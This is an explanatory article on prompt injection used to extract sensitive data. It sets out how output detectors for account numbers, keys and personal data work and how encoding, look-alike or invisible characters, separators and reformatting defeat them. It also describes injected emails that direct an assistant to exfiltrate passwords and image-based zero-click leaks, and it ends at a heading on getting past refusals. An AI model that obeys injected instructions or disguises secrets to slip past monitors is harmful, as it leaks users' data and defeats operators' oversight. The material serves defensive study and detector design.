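# Prompt injection that evades sensitive-data detection: encoding, translation and indirect extraction

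## Prompt injection, sensitive data and where detectors stand

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An untrusted party supplies text that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the application's operator or user. Attackers often use it to steal data. A model that answers customers or sorts email usually has access to confidential data, such as account records, passwords and private documents, and an injected instruction can make the model disclose it. Many operators therefore check the model's output with a detector, which is software that inspects text for sensitive data. A detector looks for that data in the forms its makers expected, so it may miss the same data when it is encoded in Base64 (a scheme that rewrites any data in 64 plain characters), translated into another language, or split across several answers.

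The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second on its August 2026 list for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Injection ranked first on practitioners' judgement, though it would not make the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because security teams fight injection hard. That may be right, but the count would look the same if attackers had easier ways in. For disclosure, the practitioners' ranking and the incident record agree closely. Disclosure often happens without an attacker, as when a user types something confidential into a system and it later turns up in another conversation.

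### Why a model follows text it should only read

Properly written older software keeps commands and data apart. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type SQL into a web form and have the database run it. The fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. An application joins its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, usually hidden from the user), the user's question and any retrieved document into one run of text. The model then predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of that text, and nothing in that step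 separates commands from data.

Developers label the text they give chat models by role, such as system, user or tool output, and training is supposed to teach the models to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models internally track these labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they relabelled real user messages as tool output, the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent across four models, and "tool" never exceeded 20 percent. This suggests that the models internally represent text that sounds like a user's as user text, even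 when it is labelled otherwise.

This confusion is linked to actual data theft. In a further test, Ye and colleagues hid a command in web pages that an agent (a model able to use tools) had to summarise. The command, to send a secret file to an outside server, stayed the same, and only the text around it varied. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70 percent when it registered most. They probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

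Sources differ on how permanent the weakness is. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that outsiders can talk into misusing its privileges. On this view the risk never goes away, and an application that cannot tolerate it should perhaps not use a language model. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the boundary into the model itself. It rotates the embeddings of data, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, so that a word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. The change improves separation but does not guarantee it, so for now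 it seems wise to plan for injections that succeed. OWASP's 2026 advice also assumes the boundary will eventually fail, and recommends limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. For example, a visitor to the website of Norvane Power, an invented electricity supplier, might pose as a company engineer and persuade the customer-service bot to give out the account details for a certain address. The attacker then receives the details directly in the chat window.

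Indirect injection puts the attacker's text in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email, a file or a tool result. Suppose an office worker, Tomas, has an assistant that summarises his inbox. A stranger sends him an email with a paragraph telling the assistant to find a password in his older mail and send it to an outside address. When Tomas asks for his morning summary, the assistant reads that paragraph along with everything else and may act on it. In a July 2025 description of its defences, Microsoft noted that attackers can hide such text from the user, for instance in white letters on a white background, but that a plain text file works too.

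The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's advice singles out the same two settings, public chatbots and assistants with access to email, files or business systems. They differ in how the data gets out. The stranger who wrote to Tomas never sees the assistant's summary, and so needs some other outgoing channel, meaning any route by which the system's behaviour reaches an outsider. Microsoft lists several, including links, tool calls and images that a browser fetches from the attacker's server with the stolen data in the web address. Such an image can leak data without a click from the victim, and "zero-click" attacks are still appearing, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported on December 5 in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

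OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* lists personal identifiers, financial details, health records, confidential business data, credentials and legal documents as sensitive information. Attackers can also target the system prompt, and the 2026 list, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, has a separate entry for "hidden context exposure" in eighth place. Data can also leak without an attack, as in an OWASP scenario where a user receives another user's personal data because of poor data handling.

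Whether a disclosure is a breach depends on who receives it. Norvane's bot is allowed to give a customer's account number to that customer but to nobody else. A detector that inspects only the text of the reply cannot distinguish the two cases.

### One record and four places for a control

Norvane's database holds a record for an invented customer: Ilse Maren, 14 Quay Lane, account KV-4471-9026. Every Norvane account number has two letters followed by two groups of four digits. When a visitor mentions 14 Quay Lane, the application fetches the record and pastes it into the model's input, next to a system prompt with a rule that the bot may discuss an account only with its holder. The model writes a reply, which the application sends to the visitor's browser. Norvane can place a control at four points along this path.

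An injection detector checks incoming text for hostile instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft's version is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. David C is wary of defenses that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly.

The model itself may then refuse. The rule in the system prompt makes refusal more likely, but OWASP warns that models may not always follow such restrictions and that prompt injection can bypass them.

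After the model comes the output filter, a detector between the model's answer and its recipient, with the power to block or redact. Norvane's filter searches each reply for the shape of an account number. (Other detectors use trained classifiers or comparison with stored records.)

The final point of control is the outgoing channel, where an application can decline to load images from unknown servers or make the user approve each email before it leaves. These controls are appealing largely because they don't require any analysis of the data. Microsoft calls a defence deterministic when it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic when it only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Its injection detector is probabilistic, while its block on certain image links is deterministic.

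Norvane's chatbot, however, sends data out through its reply window, which can't be closed without shutting down the service. The output filter is often the last control against direct injection. A better design would never fetch Ilse's record for a visitor who has not logged in as Ilse. This follows a rule David C endorses, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

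Suppose the visitor has got past the injection detector and the model has not refused. If the reply contains "KV-4471-9026", the filter matches the pattern and blocks it. If the reply spells the digits out as words, the pattern does not match, but the visitor can still read the number. Encodings, translations and scattered hints work the same way, because the visitor can recover the sensitive data from text that does not match the pattern.

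### The precedent in network security

Network engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied network intrusion detection systems, which search copies of a network's traffic for signs of attack. Most of these systems looked for specific strings, such as "phf", which marked a well-known attack on web servers. But traffic travels in small packets that the receiving machine has to reassemble. The detection system has to reassemble them too, and can only predict how the receiving machine will handle them.

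Sometimes a monitor accepts a packet that the receiving machine discards. An attacker can then add junk to the stream so that the machine assembles ATTACK while the monitor assembles ATXTACK and finds no match. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. Making the monitor stricter can create the opposite problem, which they called evasion. If the monitor rejects a packet that the machine accepts, it can end up with ATTCK when the machine receives ATTACK. They tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found them all vulnerable to both attacks.

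Some of these faults were simple bugs that a vendor could fix by checking a field it had neglected. Others could not be fixed by inspecting packets more carefully. When two fragments of a packet overlapped and disagreed, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux kept the newer data for some kinds of overlap. A monitor therefore needed a second source of information to determine which version the target would use. Ptacek and Newsham called such cases "ambiguous".

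An output filter is in much the same position as those monitors, except that the recipient is a person instead of a machine. Stray characters inside an account number work like insertion, because a reader skips over them. An account number in an attachment that the filter never opens works like evasion.

Output filters differ from the 1998 monitors in two ways. The monitors only observed traffic, so an attacker who crashed one left the network open, whereas a filter sits in the path and can hold every reply until it has finished checking. But the filter's designer knows less about the recipient. Ptacek and Newsham could read an operating system's source code and list the points at which it drops a packet, while nobody can list all the ways a human reader might recover hidden data, such as knowing Hungarian, using a decoder or remembering an earlier answer.

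### Three failures, and how to measure them

When the visitor obtains Ilse's account number, three things have gone wrong. The injection detector missed the hostile instruction, the model did not refuse, and the output filter missed the disclosure. Each failure can happen without the others, though people tend to group them together as "the attack worked". The model may refuse a request that the injection detector missed, so no data is disclosed. An output filter can also miss a disclosure without an attack. For example, the bot might confuse two customers and give one of them the other's number in words, because the site's voice mode spells out digits. Training the model to refuse more often would not help the filter detect that number.

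The attack success rate, the most common figure in this field, is the share of attempts that obtained protected data, as each test defines success. In one experiment with agents, Ye and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. This measures how often a model follows an injection, but not whether a filter on the outgoing traffic would have recognised the file. The rate also depends heavily on the attack. Standard injections succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26 percent of the time. A different style of injection succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time on the same models. A low rate against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, is a harder test.

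Detectors need their own measures, and the usual ones today are recall, the share of real disclosures that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real disclosures. Ptacek and Newsham mention researchers who used "completeness" for how few attacks a monitor missed and "accuracy" for how few false alarms it raised. Suppose Norvane tests its filter on 10,000 replies, of which 200 disclose an account number. The filter raises 180 alarms, and 150 of them are correct. Its recall is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent, and its precision is 150 out of 180, or about 83 percent. Norvane could raise recall by flagging any run of eight digits or number words, but the filter would then also block phone numbers and meter readings, and precision would drop.

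Recall also depends on which disclosures the testers include. Suppose 150 of those 200 disclosures had the account number in its usual form and 50 had it in words, and the filter caught all 150 but none of the 50. Its overall recall would be 75 percent, yet it would catch nothing when a visitor knows to ask for the number in words. With 190 in the usual form and 10 in words, the same filter would score 95 percent.

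## How detectors recognise sensitive data, and what they miss in ordinary text

Norvane's output filter recognises account numbers by their format. Other detectors measure how random a string is, compare text with stored secrets, use a trained model to label names and numbers, or ask a language model whether the text contains sensitive data. Each method requires different preparation and relies on a different property of the text. Knowing what a detector was prepared with and which property it relies on makes it much easier to predict what it will miss, even in undisguised text.

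### Patterns and checksums

A pattern detector uses regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of a string's format. Norvane's engineers needed to know the format of account numbers but not the numbers, so the pattern also covers new customers. The detector checks only which characters appear and in what order, which makes it fast and easy to audit, but it also matches a boiler part code in the same format, such as TR-2210-4858.

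For payment cards, a checksum called the Luhn check removes most such accidents. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. Card issuers choose the last digit of each number so that this sum is a multiple of 10.

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which Visa's *testing guide* lists as working only in its test environment, passes the Luhn check. The check doubles every second digit, starting here with the leading 4, which becomes 8. The other seven doubled digits are 1s, which become 2s and add up to 14. The eight digits left unchanged are all 1s and add up to 8. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, and the number passes because 30 is a multiple of 10. If the final digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

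The Luhn check was designed to catch typing errors, and it catches any single wrong digit. Detectors use it because nine out of ten random digit strings fail it. The remaining tenth pass, so a shop with 16-digit order numbers would still get false alarms. Nearby text can help reduce these. In Microsoft's card detector, as defined in *Credit card number*, a string of 14 to 19 digits that passes the Luhn check counts as a low-confidence match. It becomes a high-confidence match if an expiry date or a phrase such as "card number" appears within 300 characters. The detector also ignores numbers reserved for testing, so an administrator who tests it with one may wrongly conclude that it is switched off.

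Whether a pattern matches can also depend on the characters next to the secret, in ways the pattern's makers did not intend. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from each rule's own regular expression and placed them in the kinds of source code where real ones occur. Mishra's own scanner detected at least 99.7 percent of them in ten contexts, but only 52 percent when the credential ended in a hyphen. Some rules required a "word boundary" after the credential, a point where a letter or digit meets some other character, and a hyphen followed by a quotation mark does not form one. This can happen without an attacker because some credentials end in a hyphen by chance. In one common token format, the rule misses one in 64 tokens for this reason. Mishra's first repair looked plausible but broke two rules completely in a case they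 had previously handled.

### Randomness scores

Passwords and API keys (strings that programs use to identify themselves to each other) often have no fixed format. A machine-made key does tend to look random, however, and a detector can measure that with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that one character makes up, and the sum runs over each distinct character. In "password", the letter s makes up a quarter of the string and six other letters make up an eighth each, which gives 2.75 bits per character. The invented key q7Zt2mXv9KdR4bLs never repeats a character and scores 4 bits, the maximum for its length. The detector flags any string that scores above a preset limit. Its makers have to choose a sensible limit, but they don't need to know the format of the secrets or have a list of them.

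That limit is difficult to choose because Ilse's account number, KV-4471-9026, scores 3.25 bits, and so does "14 Quay Lane". Any limit low enough to catch the number would also flag many street addresses. According to the documentation for *detect secrets*, an open-source scanner, lower limits find more potential secrets but create more false positives. Human-chosen passwords are also a problem. Yelp (2018) acknowledged in *Yelp's Secret Detector* that entropy scoring can miss inherently bad passwords because it assumes some randomness in the secret.

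Random-looking strings that are not secrets are also common. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in live web applications, found that entropy scoring produces many false positives on the compressed JavaScript that websites send to browsers, where hashed file names and encoded images score about as high as keys. The study's main remedy is context, since a random string stored under the name "apiKey" is much more likely to be a credential than one standing alone. GitGuardian's *generic high entropy secret* describes a detector that only flags strings of at least 16 characters assigned to a variable whose name contains a word such as "secret", "token" or "credential". This suits source code, but such a rule would rarely apply to a chatbot's reply, which usually contains no variable names.

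### Comparison with known secrets

Norvane has a list of every account number it has issued. A filter could compare each reply with that list and ignore everything else. Two letters and eight digits allow 67.6 billion combinations, so if Norvane has 300,000 customers, a random string of the right shape has about a 1 in 225,000 chance of matching a real account. The boiler part number would almost certainly pass. The list could also record who holds each account, so the filter could allow Ilse's number only in replies to Ilse, which a pattern cannot do.

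The drawback is that the makers must have the secrets. The list of secrets needs updating with every new customer, and it is one more copy of the data to protect. Exact comparison also works badly for short or common values. If the list included street names, every mention of a lane or a quay might trigger a match.

For longer texts, such as a confidential report or a system prompt, a detector can count overlapping word sequences instead. *PRISM* (2026) computes the share of three-token sequences in a model's output that also occur in the protected source. It does this during generation, but the same calculation works on a finished reply. Suppose Norvane's system prompt contains the sentence "The bot may discuss an account only with its holder", and the bot tells a visitor, "I may discuss an account only with its holder." If each word counts as one token, six of the reply's seven three-word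 sequences are in the prompt, an overlap of 86 percent. If the bot instead replies, "Only the account holder can talk to me about it", the visitor learns the same rule, but the overlap is zero.

The method relies on matching sequences of words. Shorter sequences still match after small edits, but they also match stock phrases that unrelated business documents share. Longer sequences reduce these accidental matches, but changing a single word breaks more of them.

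### Trained recognisers

None of these methods would reliably find a customer's name. Names have no fixed format, they are not random, and a list of them would also match many ordinary English words. To detect names and addresses, developers train a model on text in which people or other models have marked the sensitive parts.

de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe a recent example. The model reads a text once and scores every token against 33 labels. One label means "nothing sensitive". The other 32 mark the beginning, middle or end of one of eight types of data, or a single token that is an item by itself. In "Ilse Maren lives at 14 Quay Lane", treating each word as a token, "Ilse" should get the label for the beginning of a person's name and "Maren" the label for its end. A second step picks the best sequence of labels for the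 whole text and rules out impossible ones, such as an end without a beginning. Users can adjust this step to mark more text or less, trading precision for recall.

A trained recogniser relies on the surrounding words as well as the form of the data. De Bourcy and colleagues measured this by testing the model on about 1,200 personal details with no other text, and on similar sets with a clue before or after the detail, such as "This is my home landline number". Recall was 0.584 with no clue, 0.705 with the clue after the detail and 0.863 with the clue before it. For phone numbers, recall rose from 0.318 with no clue to 0.919 with one in front. Recall for account numbers was 0.797 even without a clue.

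This matters for a chatbot because the clue is often in the question. If a visitor asks for the account number at 14 Quay Lane and the bot replies with only the number, the visitor knows what it is, but an output filter that receives only the reply lacks that clue.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such a number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, think that for most types of number the text should make the category clear. Under their rules, 4111 1111 1111 1111 counts as a card number after "my credit card number is" but not after "your order number is". They relabelled a public benchmark to match, removing cases such as "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the original labels treated as containing a passport number. Their detector's recall on social security numbers was 0.923 under the new labels and 0.237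 under the old ones, with the same texts and the same output. Their rule makes sense for scanning a company's email, but the old labels may suit prompt injection better, because an attacker who has asked for the number already knows what it is.

### A language model as judge

The last method is to give the reply to a second language model and ask whether it discloses anything it should not. The makers write a description of what to protect instead of supplying a format or thousands of labelled examples. Because the second model relies on meaning, it can in principle recognise a disclosure that has no typical form, such as a remark that Ilse has fallen behind on her bills.

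Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, compared language models acting as judges with simpler detectors. They gave six models invented personal details of 11 types along with a policy against repeating them, asked for the details anyway, and ran each detector on the output. Recall was 0.414 for simple pattern rules, 0.560 for a trained recogniser, 0.492 for a small language model acting as judge, and 0.848 for a much stronger one.

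Even the strong judge was not always the best choice. The trained recogniser did better when the researchers weighted errors by the harm a leak would do, because the judge occasionally missed card and social security numbers. The judge also did very badly on the output of one model that produced long reasoning, although it was nearly perfect on two others. During development, judges sometimes repeated parts of their instructions and gave overly long answers, which risked leaking more data. Ahrend and colleagues also note that attackers can target the judge's own prompt, as they can with any language model that reads untrusted text.

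Other comparisons also favour large models, with reservations. On the most sensitive items in *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for personal data, a rule-based hybrid had a recall of 0.07, against 0.74 and 0.77 for two large language models. However, the models used to review the benchmark raised the most doubts about this ranking by sensitivity, so odd classifications may explain part of the gap. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) found that language models regularly miss people's names in short texts when the context is ambiguous.

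Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, which tested 11 detectors on seven sets of clinical and general documents. The study was mainly about what happens when software replaces real identifiers with fake ones, but it also reports results for the original documents. On those, the rule-based detector missed 38 percent of the marked items, a trained recogniser missed 30 percent, and nine language models missed between 14 and 56 percent. Some of the marked items were generic places or names from encyclopaedias, so not every miss would have harmed anyone. Most of the language models were small, and today's strongest would probably do better, but running one on every reply adds cost and delay.

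### Irregular text without an attacker

All five methods work best on tidy text, but people often write untidily. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) measured how untidy text affects detection when nobody is trying to evade it. They built 100 clean examples with proper punctuation and capitals, and 560 irregular ones in seven groups of 80: run-on sentences, chatty messages, abbreviations, typing errors, several types of data in one line, ambiguous words, and mixed languages. They then ran three kinds of detector: a trained recogniser, a hybrid that uses patterns for numbers and a trained recogniser for names and places, and a small language model (3 billion parameters) prompted to list personal data. They scored each detector only on the types of data it fully supports.

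| Recall, clean text → irregular text | Trained recogniser | Pattern hybrid | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supported types | 0.853 → 0.706 | 0.893 → 0.780 | 0.917 → 0.787 |
| Locations | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.725 → 0.457 | 0.938 → 0.471 |
| People's names | 0.967 → 0.951 | 0.967 → 0.951 | 0.733 → 0.777 |
| US social security numbers | not supported | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.922 |
| IP addresses | not supported | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.863 |
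| Credit card numbers | not supported | 0.900 → 0.700 | 1.000 → 0.543 |

All three detectors missed more sensitive data in irregular text. Their precision hardly changed, so the typical error was a missed detection rather than an additional false alarm.

Scores fell most for locations. The first two detectors have identical scores there because the hybrid uses the same recogniser for places, so the second score doesn't independently confirm the first. The language model's score fell partly because it often included the town in a longer street address instead of listing it separately, which the scoring counted as a missed location. The model also found many of the card numbers but labelled them as social security numbers. A filter that blocks any reply containing personal data would still have blocked the replies in both cases. Such mistakes matter more if a filter blocks some types of data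 and only logs others.

Patterns worked most consistently on rigid formats. The hybrid found every social security number and IP address in both sets, because messy text around a number does not change its format. Card numbers have a looser format, and people write them with unusual spacing or none, so the hybrid's recall on them fell from 0.900 to 0.700. It also missed email addresses spelled out with the word "at", a common way to avoid spam. The language model handled typing errors best, but unlike the other two detectors, it sometimes gave answers too malformed for the software to read. This happened on 14 of the 560 irregular examples, and all the sensitive data in those texts went undetected.

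Zafar and Nowaczyk report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for text that mixes languages, such as "My nombre is Carlos". The trained recogniser scored 0.660, the hybrid 0.731 and the language model 0.817. Each is about 0.03 below the same detector's score on irregular text as a whole, so mixed-language text was only somewhat harder than average. The test sentences are English with a few foreign words, so these scores give little evidence of how well a detector covers another language.

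The exact figures should be read cautiously for several reasons. The language model was tiny by current standards and had no training for the task. The researchers made all the data by filling templates with generated details, including invented towns such as "Salaston". Detectors almost never recognised these towns, which probably lowers the location scores in both sets. Each irregular group also came from only eight templates, each filled ten times, so its samples were not independent tests. Mishra had the same problem when testing three code scanners, so counted ten credential types instead of hundreds of samples, and found no statistically significant differences in recall between the scanners. The direction of Zafar and Nowaczyk's result still seems sound, since it appeared in all three detectors and fits how each works.

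They propose running all three kinds of detector side by side. A disclosure gets through only if every detector misses it, but the detectors' false alarms also add up.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose Norvane's bot sends a million replies, and 100 of them disclose an account number to the wrong person. The filter has a recall of 90 percent, so it catches 90 of these disclosures. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless replies, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alarms are real.

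Most of the filter's alarms are false, even though both of its rates look respectable, because disclosures are so rare that 1 percent of everything else vastly outnumbers them. If the filter blocks what it flags, 9,999 customers get no answer to a harmless question. If staff instead spend a minute checking each alarm, they will work 168 hours to find 90 disclosures. At some point Norvane would switch the filter off, or the staff would start dismissing alarms without reading them.

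This limits how low a detector's threshold can be set. If Norvane lowers the filter's threshold so that recall rises to 99 percent and the false-alarm rate rises to 5 percent, the filter catches nine more disclosures but raises 39,996 more false alarms, over 4,400 for each extra disclosure caught. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 percent would leave only about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. But a filter that strict must ignore anything slightly doubtful, so it would probably miss disclosures in an unusual form.

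Recall figures therefore mean little without a false-alarm rate measured on realistic traffic. Hsu and Berlin set every detector in their comparison to wrongly flag at most 0.1 percent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured recall on two benchmarks. On one benchmark, their own detector found 97.6 percent of card numbers, while two larger rivals found 68.5 and 56.8 percent. But the limit applied to each type of data separately, so a filter that checks for all 12 of their types could wrongly flag up to 1.2 percent of conversations.

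The false-alarm rate also depends on what the text is about. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested a general-purpose detector on tutoring conversations full of numbers. Its recall reached 78 percent, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was personal data, because it often labelled mathematics as identifiers. Norvane's replies are full of meter readings, tariffs and dates, so it should expect something similar. Synthetic test data can also give a misleading picture of false alarms. When Mishra ran three scanners on 292,527 lines of real code, their ranking by false alarms was the reverse of their ranking on synthetic examples.

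A second stage can reduce false alarms. *Argus* (2025) observes that false positives frequently overwhelm code scanners, and treats a pattern match as evidence for a language model to weigh instead of a final verdict. If a language model judge at Norvane dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and upheld 90 percent of the real ones, 81 disclosures and about 100 false alarms would remain. The judge would process some 10,000 replies instead of a million, so Norvane could afford a strong model. But overall recall would fall from 90 to 81 percent, and the judge could not recover the ten disclosures that the first stage missed.

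Norvane could also raise the base rate by having the filter inspect only the replies most likely to contain a disclosure. Suppose all 100 disclosures occur among the 20,000 replies for which the application had fetched a customer's record for a visitor who was not logged in. If the filter inspects only those, it still catches 90 disclosures but raises just 199 false alarms, so almost a third of its alarms are real. Norvane could then make the filter much more sensitive. If the filter inspects the full million, each additional form of an account number it looks for, starting with digits written as words, adds to a total of false alarms that Norvane has to keep small.

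## Encoding, character changes and reformatting

Researchers have mostly tested four kinds of rewriting: reversible encodings, look-alike or invisible characters, separators inside a string, and structured formats such as configuration files. Each removes a different property of the text, so a filter that handles one may fail completely on another.

### Four ways to rewrite a key

Suppose Norvane's bot fetches meter readings with the API key nvk_q7Zt2mXv9KdR4bLs. The output filter can look for the key's format (the prefix "nvk_" followed by 16 letters or digits), for random-looking strings, or for text that matches a stored copy of the key.

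An encoding rewrites the key in other symbols by a rule that anyone can reverse. Hexadecimal replaces each character with a two-symbol code, so the key becomes 6e766b5f71375a74326d5876394b645234624c73. That string no longer has the key's format or matches the stored copy. The randomness score varies by encoding. The original key scores 4.2 bits per character and its Base64 form 4.5, but the hexadecimal form scores only 3.5, because a string made from 16 symbols can't score above 4. A filter that flags strings scoring above 4 bits would catch the original and the Base64 form but miss the hexadecimal one. Spelling out digits as words is also an encoding, though people can read it without software.

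Look-alike characters have different numbers in Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's scripts its own number. If the bot writes the key with a Cyrillic K instead of a Latin K, the visitor sees the usual key while the filter receives a different string. Invisible characters have a similar effect. A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen, so a key can contain dozens of them and look the same. The thief has to remove or replace the added characters before the key will work.

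Separators can break the string up, as in "nvk_ q7Zt 2mXv 9KdR 4bLs". All the characters remain in order, but a pattern that requires an unbroken run does not match. A randomness detector that scores one word at a time gets five four-character pieces, none of which can score above 2 bits. A fallback check in *PRISM*, which looks for eight-character pieces of a stored secret, would also find nothing.

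A structured format places the key inside something like a settings file. YAML, a common format for such files, puts a name, a colon and a value on each line. The key stays whole, and a label such as "api_key" beside it may help a detector that uses context. The characters next to the key can still cause detection problems at its edges, as Mishra found with hyphens and quotation marks. But structured formats matter mainly because they affect whether the model refuses.

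| Class | What the detector loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible encoding | The original characters and format | A public rule for recovering the key, and often a random look |
| Look-alike or invisible characters | The exact characters | The key's appearance on screen |
| Separators inside the string | The unbroken run | Every original character, in order |
| Structured format | The surrounding sentence | The whole key |

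### Detection before and after rewriting

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested three of these classes in *PRISM*. They rewrote secrets such as keys and passwords in eight ways, using encodings, invisible characters and separators, and recorded how often each detector still caught them.

Four pattern-based or randomness-based scanners caught 61 to 99 percent of the unchanged secrets. Adding a space after every four characters hurt detection the most, reducing each scanner's rate to about 4 percent. The randomness-based scanner still caught 89 to 97 percent when the rewriting added no spaces. This fits with the fact that a letter-shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, leaves a string's entropy (a measure of its randomness) unchanged.

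The detection rates of two trained classifiers fell from above 80 percent to 0.5 percent on hexadecimal. A language model acting as judge caught 37 percent of the unchanged secrets and 1 percent of those with dots between the characters, but more than 80 percent after two of the full encodings. It may have treated a block of unreadable text as more suspicious than a plain password.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tests whether a model that screens text lets an encoded secret through because it cannot read the encoding or despite having read it. The study does this by having the underlying model write out the decoded text. Decoding everything beforehand would help in the first case but do little in the second.

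The researchers' own monitor performed best in *PRISM*, catching at least 95.9 percent of the secrets after every change. It uses the model's token probabilities as well as its text.

These results are good evidence that text-based detectors are brittle, but weaker evidence for ranking the detection methods. Tapwal and colleagues built both the monitor and the tasks, which were all synthetic, and their table gives no sample count. The percentages for the scanners and the monitor could all be fractions of 74 secrets, but most of those for the trained classifiers and the judge could not, so the two groups may have been tested differently. The researchers did not test paraphrases or layered encodings.

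Some trained recognisers perform better than this. De Bourcy and colleagues tested theirs on about 1,200 texts in which personal details and secrets had odd spacing, line breaks, look-alike symbols, spelled-out digits and similar changes. Recall ranged from 63 to 98 percent depending on the change. The examples in their paper include clues such as "my personal cell number is", which probably helped. Precision ranged from 27 to 95 percent and was lowest for details spelled out in the phonetic alphabet, because the model mistook words like "Charlie" and "Oscar" for people's names.

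### Monitoring the model as it writes

When a model writes ordinary prose, many next tokens are plausible. When it copies a key from its input, only one is correct, so nearly all the probability falls on that token. Entropy can measure this too, if one applies it to the model's probabilities for the next token instead of to the characters in a string. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of at least q and can choose among V tokens. As long as q is greater than 1/V, the entropy H at that step has an upper limit:

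H ≤ −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) + (1 − q) log₂(V − 1)

With q = 0.9 and V = 32,000, the entropy is at most 0.47 + 1.50 = 1.97 bits, compared with about 15 bits for a model guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. Entropy must therefore drop when a model copies a key reliably, whatever the key's format.

However, low entropy does not prove a leak, because it also occurs when a model recites an office address or finishes a stock phrase. In the runs that Tapwal and colleagues used for training, entropy averaged 9 percent of its maximum in outputs that leaked a secret and 18 percent in those that did not. The standard deviation was 14 percentage points in both groups, so the two overlapped heavily.

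The monitor therefore combines 16 signals into a risk score between 0 and 1. It lets a token through if the score is below 0.3, masks the token if the score is at least 0.3 but below 0.6, and stops the reply at 0.6 or above. The trained version gave the most weight to a text pattern for credential-like strings, ahead of either measure of the model's certainty.

The results on rewritten secrets are therefore puzzling. The average risk score stayed between 0.749 and 0.751 across all eight changes, though hexadecimal should have affected at least the text signals. Tapwal and colleagues do not state whether the model itself wrote the rewritten secrets. If they changed the secrets after the model had finished, the probabilities would come from ordinary copying, and the test would be weak evidence about a model that encodes as it writes. They also say that encoded leaks are outside the scope of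 the evaluation. The monitor let no secret through in their main benchmark of 2,000 tasks, but that benchmark counted only plain-text secrets as leaks.

Its false-alarm rate is also unclear. Tapwal and colleagues report no false alarms, yet about 31 percent of the clean tasks scored between 0.65 and 0.75, above the threshold for stopping a reply. They also warn that harmless certificates and hashes (fingerprints that software computes from files) may trigger the monitor.

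A different approach is to examine the model's internal activity before it writes anything. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, recorded activity in the last quarter of a model's layers at the end of the prompt. They measured how far it departed from activity on 500 harmless prompts and trained a small classifier on those distances. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored 0.998 at separating attempts to obtain credentials from harmless prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Four text-based detectors scored 0.73 to 0.90. They also got worse on several encodings and other disguises that the researchers had kept out of training, while the classifier's performance stayed stable.

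The form of the reply cannot affect a check that runs before the reply exists. But the classifier may partly be detecting how people ask for credentials, and Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they have not tested whether a classifier trained on one model works on another. The classifier's false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent, which would mean about 15,000 false alarms in Norvane's million replies. Chauhan and Revankar's method also requires access to the model's internals, and the full version of *PRISM* requires its token probabilities. A company that rents a model often has neither. Without the probabilities, *PRISM* had a leak rate of 1.4 percent on a subset of 200 tasks.

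### Requests that get past a refusal

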